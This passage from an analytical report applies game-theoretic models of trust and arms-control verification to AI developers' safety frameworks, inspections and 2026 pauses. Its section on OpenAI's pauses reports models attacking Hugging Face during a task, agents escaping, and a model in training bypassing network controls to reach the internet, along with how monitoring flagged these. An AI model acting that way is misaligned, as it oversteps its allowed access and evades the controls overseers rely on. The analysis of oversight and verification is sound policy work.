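An actor can also reassure a rival by taking a risk. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models how states do this, and Kydd developed the idea in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Each state in the model is either a security seeker, which prefers to return cooperation, or an expansionist, which prefers to exploit it. Kydd found that reassurance is possible if security seekers are more willing than expansionists to take risks for mutual cooperation. They generally are, because both types lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only the expansionist gives something up by not exploiting its rival.

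The states play twice, and see each other's first move before choosing again. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated the game with these payoffs:

| Type | Both cooperate | It exploits its rival | Both compete | Its rival exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Expansionist | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If they played only once, a security seeker would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival was one too. A first round with different stakes changes this. Let *t* be the chance that the rival is a security seeker, and let the first round be worth α times as much as the second. An expansionist that pretends to be friendly in the first round gives up α, whatever its rival does. In return, it can win 2 in the second round if it has fooled a security seeker, which is worth 2*t* on average. It therefore drops the pretence if α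 is greater than 2*t*. A security seeker that cooperates loses α if it meets an expansionist, but gains α now and 2 later if it meets another security seeker. It takes the risk if *t*(α + 2) is at least (1 − *t*)α. When *t* is below one half, cooperation in the first round identifies a security seeker if α is between

2*t* and 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

| Chance that the rival is a security seeker | Stakes of a first round that separates the types |
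|---|---|
| 33% | 67% to 200% of the second round |
| 20% | 40% to 67% |
| 10% | 20% to 25% |

So there is always a suitable first step, however deep the distrust, as Kydd argued in the book. But when trust is low, the range of suitable stakes is very narrow, and the states have to know how low trust is to choose stakes within it. Stakes chosen for a trust level of 10% would be too small to expose an expansionist if the true level were 13%.

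Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. Unlike the AI-race experiments, theirs gave some players private payoffs that made them hostile. Everyone knew the odds of meeting a hostile player, but not whether their partner was one. As the model predicts, a cooperative first move was stronger evidence that a player was benign when cooperating was riskier. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth 20% of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first round's stakes were moderate.

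They still cooperated much less than the model predicts. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even after middling stakes. Yoder and Haynes concluded that reassurance eases the security dilemma without removing it, and that pessimists may be right about how people behave. The stakes were small in this experiment too, but it was meant to be an easy test for the theory, with simple payoffs and known odds.

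Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev. Kydd thought Gorbachev reassured the West by doing things an expansionist Soviet leader would not have done. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. It withdrew its troops from Afghanistan, and in December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The following year he let the Eastern European governments fall. An expansionist state would have lost much more from these steps than one seeking only security, because it would have needed those forces and that territory for its plans.

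This example is hard to interpret because the Soviet economy was failing, and a leader who can't afford an empire may retreat from it whatever his aims are. Rosato, who studied the same years, thought each side remained acutely uncertain about the other. Gorbachev's reforms at home are harder to explain by a shortage of money. He released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate, which also increased Western trust. Such measures carry less risk than disarmament because a foreign rival can't easily exploit them. A developer could similarly give its safety staff the power to block a release. A rival would gain little from this directly, and it would constrain a racer much more than a cautious developer.

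### Small steps and conditional promises

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to begin, in which a government announces a series of small concessions and carries out the first on schedule. It invites the other side to respond in kind but does not require it to, and it keeps enough strength to defend itself. If the other side responds well, the next steps are larger. If the other side takes advantage, the government makes a limited response and then tries again. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, which studies how distrust leads policymakers to dismiss cooperative offers, also favours step-by-step agreements, much as Jervis did.

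Osgood wanted the first steps to be too small to endanger the side taking them. But in Kydd's model, a step that risks very little is also easy to fake. If trust is at 20%, an expansionist would willingly copy a first step worth a tenth of the later stakes. A racing developer could similarly delay a minor product by a month without falling far behind. Small steps can start the process, but they should persuade a rival of very little until they become larger.

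A state can also limit the risk by promising to hold back only as long as its rivals do. In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Both superpowers had other reasons to want a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis, so the episode is only weak support for Osgood. It does show that a conditional promise needs a condition each side can check, as both could here because atmospheric tests are hard to hide.

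In the payoff example, a developer loses 1.5 by restraining throughout while its rival races. If it noticed the racing halfway through and raced from then on, it would lose about half as much, and its trust threshold would fall from 35% to about 21%. But if neither developer can see what the other is doing, a promise to pause for as long as the other does is hard to rely on. Each can suspect that the other has already stopped pausing and use that suspicion as an excuse to race.

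### What a clean inspection proves

Suppose a developer thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival is restrained. Of 100 such rivals, 20 would be restrained, and all 20 would pass an inspection that restrained actors always pass. If the inspection catches 53% of the 80 racers, about 37 of them would pass too. A rival that passes would then have a 35% chance of being restrained (20 out of about 57), which is the developer's trust threshold at *d* = 0.4.

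| Share of cheats that the inspection catches | Belief that a rival is restrained after it passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 95% | 83% |

At *d* = 0.2, where the threshold is 83%, the inspection has to catch 95% of cheats.

Honest actors may also fail an inspection because of lost records or careless staff. If one in ten did, the inspection would have to catch 58% of cheats instead of 53% for a pass to be as convincing. But inspectors can return, and two visits that each catch 32% of cheats together catch slightly more than one that catches 53%, provided that cheats who escape the first are no more likely than other cheats to escape the second.

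These calculations assume that racers cheat regardless of the risk of detection. That risk may deter them, as it did the countries in Gan's model. A racer that sees no danger gets 10 if it keeps to mutual restraint. If it cheats, it gets 12 if it escapes detection and 5 if its rival finds out in time and races too. The average is 12 − 7*q*, so cheating is worse than restraint once *q* passes 29%. An inspection that catches 30% of cheats would be enough to deter this racer, although the same inspection raises belief only from 20% to 26% if racers cheat regardless. The rival doesn't need to share the developer's fears, as long as it understands what it would lose. A racer that valued sole victory at 20 would be harder to deter, because *q* would have to pass 67%.

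If deterrence works on every rival, they all pass every inspection and nobody learns anything about their aims. A rival that has passed for ten years may be holding back out of conviction or only because it is being inspected, so its clean record does not justify ending the inspections.

### What else inspectors see

Rivals rarely agree to inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own arms. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

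In their model, one state may arm secretly while the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state won't cheat if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × value of the deal ≥ λ × gain from new arms − cost of arming.

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, after which everyone knows about it, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches work that hasn't yet succeeded. If λ is 5% and τ is 30%, the chance that cheating is exposed in a given period is about 34%. The faster a state can arm and the more decisive the new arms would be, the higher τ has to be. Coe and Vaynman proved that if inspectors learned nothing of military value except whether the state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could admit as many inspectors as the other side wanted.

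Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. A refusal is evidence of cheating only if an honest actor would have been more likely than a cheating one to agree, and an honest dictator who feared a coup had good reason to refuse.

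Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see such large ships being built. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its forces were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" might lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A developer may have a similar reason to keep outsiders away if it has told investors that it is closer to a breakthrough than it is.

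In the first INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The negotiators later found a narrower method, which used a sensor at one production plant to show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman suggested three things that might ease the trade-off. States can rely more on satellites and other monitoring that doesn't need the rival's help. More open societies have fewer secrets for an inspector to stumble on. A neutral body could also inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, although states might not trust such a body, since the United States infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

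Other scholars doubt that the trade-off is the first obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the technical problem of verification matters. By May 1955, for example, American and Soviet negotiators were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but declassified documents suggest that the United States did not want one, in which case no inspection scheme could have saved the treaty.

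Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification*, argued that accepting verification is itself an act of trust, because a state that admits inspectors accepts being vulnerable. Gorbachev could agree to it in the INF Treaty because he had come to see the United States differently. If they are right, inspection can't entirely replace trust. Part of Coe and Vaynman's own evidence fits this reading. They found that Soviet leaders came to see inspections as less dangerous after concluding that their generals had been protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on leaders' beliefs, which can be wrong.

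### What outsiders can check in AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the verification of AI agreements into three parts: finding the computing hardware, showing that known hardware isn't being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. It uses limits on the computing power for pre-training, the broad first phase of training, in place of direct rules about danger, because researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to write those precisely. A rival could therefore keep to the limit and still make progress in the later stages of training.

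Hardware is the easiest thing to check. A few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, and large data centres take many months to build and are visible from space. A count of chips and sites shows roughly how much computing power a rival could use, often long before that power is available. The count may leave out smaller sites, and it doesn't show what the rival uses the computing power for, so it gives information about capability but very little about conduct.

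Electricity use gives some evidence of whether a developer is holding back. A meter can show within hours whether a data centre is busy or idle, while outside measurements of heat take longer and are less exact. But a busy data centre may be training a new model or serving customers, and a developer that paused training but kept selling its existing products might use almost as much power as before. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this as a general difficulty for states that want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian uses. Turning off all the chips would be easy to verify, but few governments would accept the loss of those civilian uses.

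Training records give more detail about what the chips did. They include the size of the model, the amount of data, logs from the machines and copies of the model saved during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses methods for estimating the computing power behind a model from its training settings or from hardware use. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with a trillion parameters that learned from 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If 50,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this would take about 69 days. If the chips were busy for 140 days, the developer would need to explain what they did for the other 71 or so.

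Such a comparison could take days if the records arrived continuously, or months if the developer handed them over only after a run. But accurate records may still be incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. For AI, checking completeness would depend on finding the hardware, because a run on undeclared chips would leave no record for an outsider to examine. Records are also of little use for telling whether a developer has found a way to get more from the same computing power.

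Inspectors on site can compare the records with the machines, question staff and confirm that the model they tested is the one the company is using. A permanent team might notice a change within days, while a visiting team would have to wait until its next inspection. Inspectors would miss work at places they had no right to enter. They would also see the most secrets, including training methods that a rival could copy, so the Coe and Vaynman trade-off is most severe here. The outside evaluators that developers promised in 2026 raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but as of 2021 none had taken place.

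Of these sources, only whistleblowers are likely to reveal a rival's aims as well as its conduct, because they may have heard why the leadership made a decision. They can also reveal a project that outsiders didn't know to look for. Hidden parts of Iraq's weapons programmes came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Such a warning may come within a day or after several years, and a project with few staff may produce no whistleblower at all. The absence of one is therefore weak evidence of restraint. An accusation may also be mistaken or malicious. Legal protection for staff who report violations would make silence stronger evidence of restraint, since someone who knew of a violation would have less reason to keep quiet.

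Several checks together could catch 95% of cheats, even though no single check is likely to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. If six independent checks each caught 40% of cheats, only 0.6⁶, or about 5%, would escape them all. These figures are illustrative, because no treaty between rival states has yet applied such checks to AI, and nobody knows their real detection rates. Independence is also hard to achieve. If the power meters, the records and the inspectors all cover only the sites on one list, a site missing from the list escapes all three.

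## How AI developers judge each other's safety commitments

AI developers have no right to inspect one another, so each has to begin with what its rivals publish. The most useful documents are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer states which safeguards it will require if its models gain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Some frameworks also cover what the developer will do if a competitor is less careful. Those clauses are the best place to start for a company that wants to know whether others would match its restraint.

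### If a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or speed up AI research itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in one of these areas, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". It may lower these requirements if another developer has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

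Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The current version, 3.4 (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

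Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or one from a period in which AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it would delay until its own precautions were as good as theirs. If a competitor only finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily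 to delay.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only one developer adopted them. It warns that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar safeguards.

The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses lead to different results when a developer doesn't know how careful its rivals are.

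| What the developer knows | OpenAI | Anthropic, for a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is less careful | May lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival's | Promises a delay only if it is clearly ahead |
| All its rivals are careful | Keeps its safeguards | Promises to delay until it matches them |
| It can't tell how careful they are | Keeps its safeguards | Promises a delay only if it is clearly ahead |

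Doubt about a rival's safety commitments keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but releases Anthropic from one of its two promises to delay. The other promise does not bind Anthropic unless it has clear evidence that no rival is close in capability, which it can hardly have if competitors keep their best models in-house. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

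Requiring strong evidence about every competitor is a demanding standard. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors and thought each was 90% likely to have strong safety measures, independently of the others, it would put the chance that all five did at only 59%. In the payoff example at *d* = 0.4, a developer needed just 35% confidence to justify restraint. The comparison is rough because that example has only one rival, but a developer that waited for strong evidence would miss many worthwhile chances at mutual restraint.

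Anthropic may be more cautious in practice than it looks in the table. Some of its plans don't depend on competitors, including its plan to keep safeguards against known biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as its present ones. When it clarified the policy in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) also stressed that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. OpenAI may react to rivals without using its clause, because the internal group that judges whether safeguards are sufficient considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

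Rivals could also disagree about when a model is dangerous enough for the clauses to matter. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If OpenAI's progress tripled, it could be past Anthropic's threshold but short of its own, and its framework would not oblige it to tell Anthropic.

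### The argument over conditional promises

Anthropic's main reason for the change in February was that total risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't yet arisen, so it gave up a firm promise as a precaution.

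*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes a better reason for the change: under the old policy, a model that reached a higher capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A promise that discourages a company from reporting bad news can leave its rivals worse informed than a weaker promise would. Judgement already played a large part in deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the one for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it liked.

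Conditional promises can also reward restraint. If a developer knows that Anthropic will match good safety measures once it sees them, that developer has a reason to adopt such measures and show that it has. But if two developers each wait for strong evidence about the other, both will wait indefinitely unless one provides some first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in "legible demonstrations" of its own safety, which would help if outsiders could check them.

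A deeper flaw in comparisons with competitors is that each company can truthfully claim to add no risk, even when together they create all of it. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help terrorists in the same way, and there is a 10% chance that someone will use one of them for an attack. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorists can use another, so the risk stays at 10%. OpenAI's condition that lowering its safeguards must not meaningfully increase overall risk doesn't solve this problem, because in such a case no single company's decision increases that risk.

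Anthropic has tried to limit its use of the argument that other developers already create risk. When a decision relies partly on this argument, the company has to publish what it knows about the other developers' models, explain how the comparison affected its decision and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs explicit approval from the company's board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. These rules expose the reasoning to criticism, but they can't ensure that five separate decisions are safe in combination.

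If two developers both follow OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the less careful rival, neither can use the other's cuts as an excuse to go lower in turn, because they can't both be more protective than each other. A third company that follows no such rule could still lead both to lower their protections. When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism focused on OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements. OpenAI listed the conditions later in the same summary, so the clause is narrower than that statement suggests.

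A developer can rewrite its safety commitments, however they are worded. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It promises to publish each change by the day the change takes effect and to record what is different. A rival can therefore find out that Anthropic has dropped a commitment, but may get no advance notice.

### What developers reveal about their models

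A system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model, usually describes tests of the model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasons for its decision for major deployments, though it may withhold some details. It will also bring in outside testers for some models "when available and feasible". Its framework can require internal tests of a powerful AI agent that only its own staff use, but the promise to publish results is for major deployments, so a rival could learn little about the models that matter most to the race.

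OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that European Union law covers, and it may define catastrophic risk differently from the first. Anyone comparing OpenAI's commitments with a competitor's has to work out which document applies.

Anthropic's rules on internal models are more specific. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal models it considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. Each report describes the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so the latest one could be seven months out of date just before the next appears. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model poses much greater risks, either from automated research or from pursuing goals its developers never intended, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision. It may make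 that decision well after its staff start using the model.

The policy requires Anthropic to get an outside opinion only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see almost the full report and may disagree in public. But Anthropic selects them with the Trust's approval, and they can't block a model. A separate outside review about once a year checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not how safe the results were.

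Executives make the decisions at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can reject them or decide without the group, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide in most cases. A rival that wants to predict what either company will do under pressure has to assess those executives.

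Staff could warn the public if executives ignored the rules. Anthropic lets employees report violations anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns. In July 2026, however, it stopped sending complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them only to a group of at least 200, saying it wanted to protect sensitive information. The change may well be good security, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

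### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that surpasses human abilities. A low grade could mean poor precautions or poor disclosure, and the experts can't grade internal models they don't know about.

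The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures only how much companies disclose. It scores them on 100 questions about topics such as their data, computing power and testing. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to about 41 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed the questions. A developer that openly described weak safeguards could outscore a careful but secretive one. The index therefore indicates how much rivals can learn from a company's publications, but it is a poor guide to whether the company is showing restraint.

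At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, and by the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with published policies. The second promise is harder to check, because an outsider would have to know about models that a company had decided, or should have decided, were too dangerous to build.

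### OpenAI's pauses

The events of 2026 gave developers more to judge each other by than documents and grades. At Davos, early in the year, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. This didn't oblige Google DeepMind to do anything while even one competitor kept going, so nobody could test his sincerity unless all the others stopped.

OpenAI took more concrete steps in August, after one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI had also found that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August the company said it was pausing internal work on Astra until it had stricter controls. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness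 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it also stopped for two weeks one kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold.

These pauses were an early test of the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it in mid-August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and set out the safeguards it would require. The framework therefore seems to have slowed OpenAI down for a few weeks. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of which work had stopped, and OpenAI itself decided when the new safeguards were good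 enough.

Some of the new precautions use resources for as long as they are in place. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. If that means 20 extra units for every 100 units of work, a company with a fixed supply of chips can do only about 83% as much work as before. In CSET's terms this is an instalment cost, which a racer would rather avoid but might accept just after an embarrassing breach.

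The next pause followed another incident, on 20 September, in which a model in training used a configuration error to get past OpenAI's network controls and reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's 18 November account, puts the pause at 11 days. A rival relying on that account would not have known the pause's length until several weeks after it ended, too late to pause as well.

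OpenAI has released some evidence that its monitoring improved. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Both results come from OpenAI, but the September result is more persuasive because the replay tested the system on an incident OpenAI already knew about.

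OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's precautions from training through to release. They include safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. IT之家 reported that OpenAI admitted these measures would slow its releases. Competitors can see when OpenAI releases a product, but not how long the precautions delayed it or whether OpenAI's own staff were already using it before then.

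Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI is a careful developer, and that 90% of careful developers would pause after incidents like these. A developer that is racing would also want to prevent further breaches, so suppose 60% of those would pause too. The pauses should then raise the rival's estimate only from 40% to 50%. They show that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong, which is valuable, but they are much weaker evidence that it would go slower when nothing has gone wrong.

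### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down enough for risk prevention to keep up. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed three steps: developers would accept outside evaluators working inside their companies, democratic governments and the industry would jointly regulate the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A company could take only the first step without the cooperation of governments and rivals.

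*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should police itself at all. His suspicion is reasonable, because a leader has an interest in a common speed limit that preserves its lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, though, a leader that feared disaster would also be the first to want a pause, so either motive could explain the proposal.

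OpenAI acted on the idea two months later, announcing a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer adopting a safety measure that the head of another had called for. But OpenAI had its own reasons to seek outside scrutiny after a summer of breaches, so Amodei's essay may not have been decisive.

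The pilot addresses several of the problems that made arms inspectors unwelcome. The evaluators work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, which should limit leaks of secrets. OpenAI has rules for conversations with employees, disputes, publication, disclosure periods and conflicts of interest, including cooling-off periods. A delay before publication may protect the public if an evaluator finds a security flaw, but it also lengthens the detection lag for rivals.

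OpenAI says the evaluators examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Competitors could learn from this work whether OpenAI is careful with its current models, and Anthropic might even count it as evidence under its own competitor clauses. But competitors would not necessarily learn how fast OpenAI is building its next model, and that is the information that makes evaluators useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators with access to OpenAI's training plans could tell them, but only if OpenAI allowed the findings to be published.

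### Anthropic's delay and Google's releases

Anthropic went further at the end of November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and barred any new model that advanced the frontier from being used to develop later models for 14 days, except in safety work.

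Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gaps, the delay could use up a large part of a typical lead. That makes it better evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident. Suppose again that a rival starts with a 40% estimate that a developer is careful, and thinks that 30% of careful developers but only 5% of racers would delay a training run without an incident forcing them to. Its estimate should rise to 80% after such a delay.

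This assumes that the rival knows the delay is real. Outsiders can't see when Anthropic planned to start training, so they can't tell whether it held back deliberately or was running late. If 25% of racers would announce such a delay, either falsely or to make an ordinary setback look responsible, the rival's estimate should rise only from 40% to 44%. An embedded evaluator who had seen the original schedule could confirm the delay, which would bring the estimate much closer to what it would be if the rival knew the delay was real.

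Even simple facts about Anthropic's measures are hard to establish from outside. Diario TI reported that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety-related work and that more than 100 would follow, while La Nación reported that more than 100 had already moved. Diario TI also described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so rivals have no promise that they will continue.

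The timing of the announcement also reduced its effect on others. By 30 November, the month when training was due to begin was over, and competitors that might have delayed their own training in response had lost several weeks in which to do so. A developer that restrains itself in private may make its own models safer, but it can't start the mutual slowdown that the assurance game makes possible.

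Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Amodei's proposals. All four came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they can't have been a response to it, though critics contrasted them with Anthropic's caution. Their timing also doesn't show that Google was exploiting OpenAI's pauses, since companies prepare such products well in advance. The releases were consistent with Hassabis's January statement too, because his condition that every competitor pause had never been met.

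thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted Anthropic's broader strategy, which is to stay among the leaders and set an example that others copy. Amodei described one way this works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. thezvi liked this method but worried that recruits might exaggerate to please their new employer. His larger objection was that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead also push others to race. If he is right, a rival sees both a good example and a threat, and may react to the threat.

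### Why the companies can't simply agree

An open agreement could replace much of this guesswork, but it would be risky under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. A joint decision to delay products could be one, and a safety motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work. Competitors may agree on technical standards in some circumstances, so an agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend than one on when to release them. Published competitor clauses avoid some of this risk, because each company can set its policy alone and respond to what others have made public.

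The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to voluntary controls and audits, but not on how fast to develop AI. Auditors could therefore establish whether a company had the controls it claimed, but not whether it was going too fast. Gan's model suggests that such audits leave most of the incentive to race in place.

In his second essay, Amodei called for a law instead. He argued that compliance shouldn't be voluntary because one company that broke the rules could endanger everyone. Under his proposal, frontier developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they started training it or using it internally, as well as before release. That would address the largest gap in what developers now disclose. Every frontier developer would also have to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and regulators could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities.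 A qualified agency would set the exact thresholds.

He also wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. One would expect this gap from a company that prefers mutual restraint but fears being left behind, although a leading company hoping to slow its competitors might also ask for a longer mandatory period.

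Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had explained how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expected large companies to write rules that kept smaller ones out. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers, which partly answers the second objection. The first is harder to answer, because a developer that trusted the regulator to bind its rivals would also have to trust it not to favour them. An American law would also not cover Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are rarely more than six to 12 months behind.

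## How governments judge a rival's restraint

Officials considering an American law to slow AI have to judge what China is doing and how it would respond. Governments have spies, satellites, intercepted messages and everything their rivals publish. Even so, they have sometimes misjudged rivals badly, fearing races that weren't happening or missing real ones.

### The German atomic bomb

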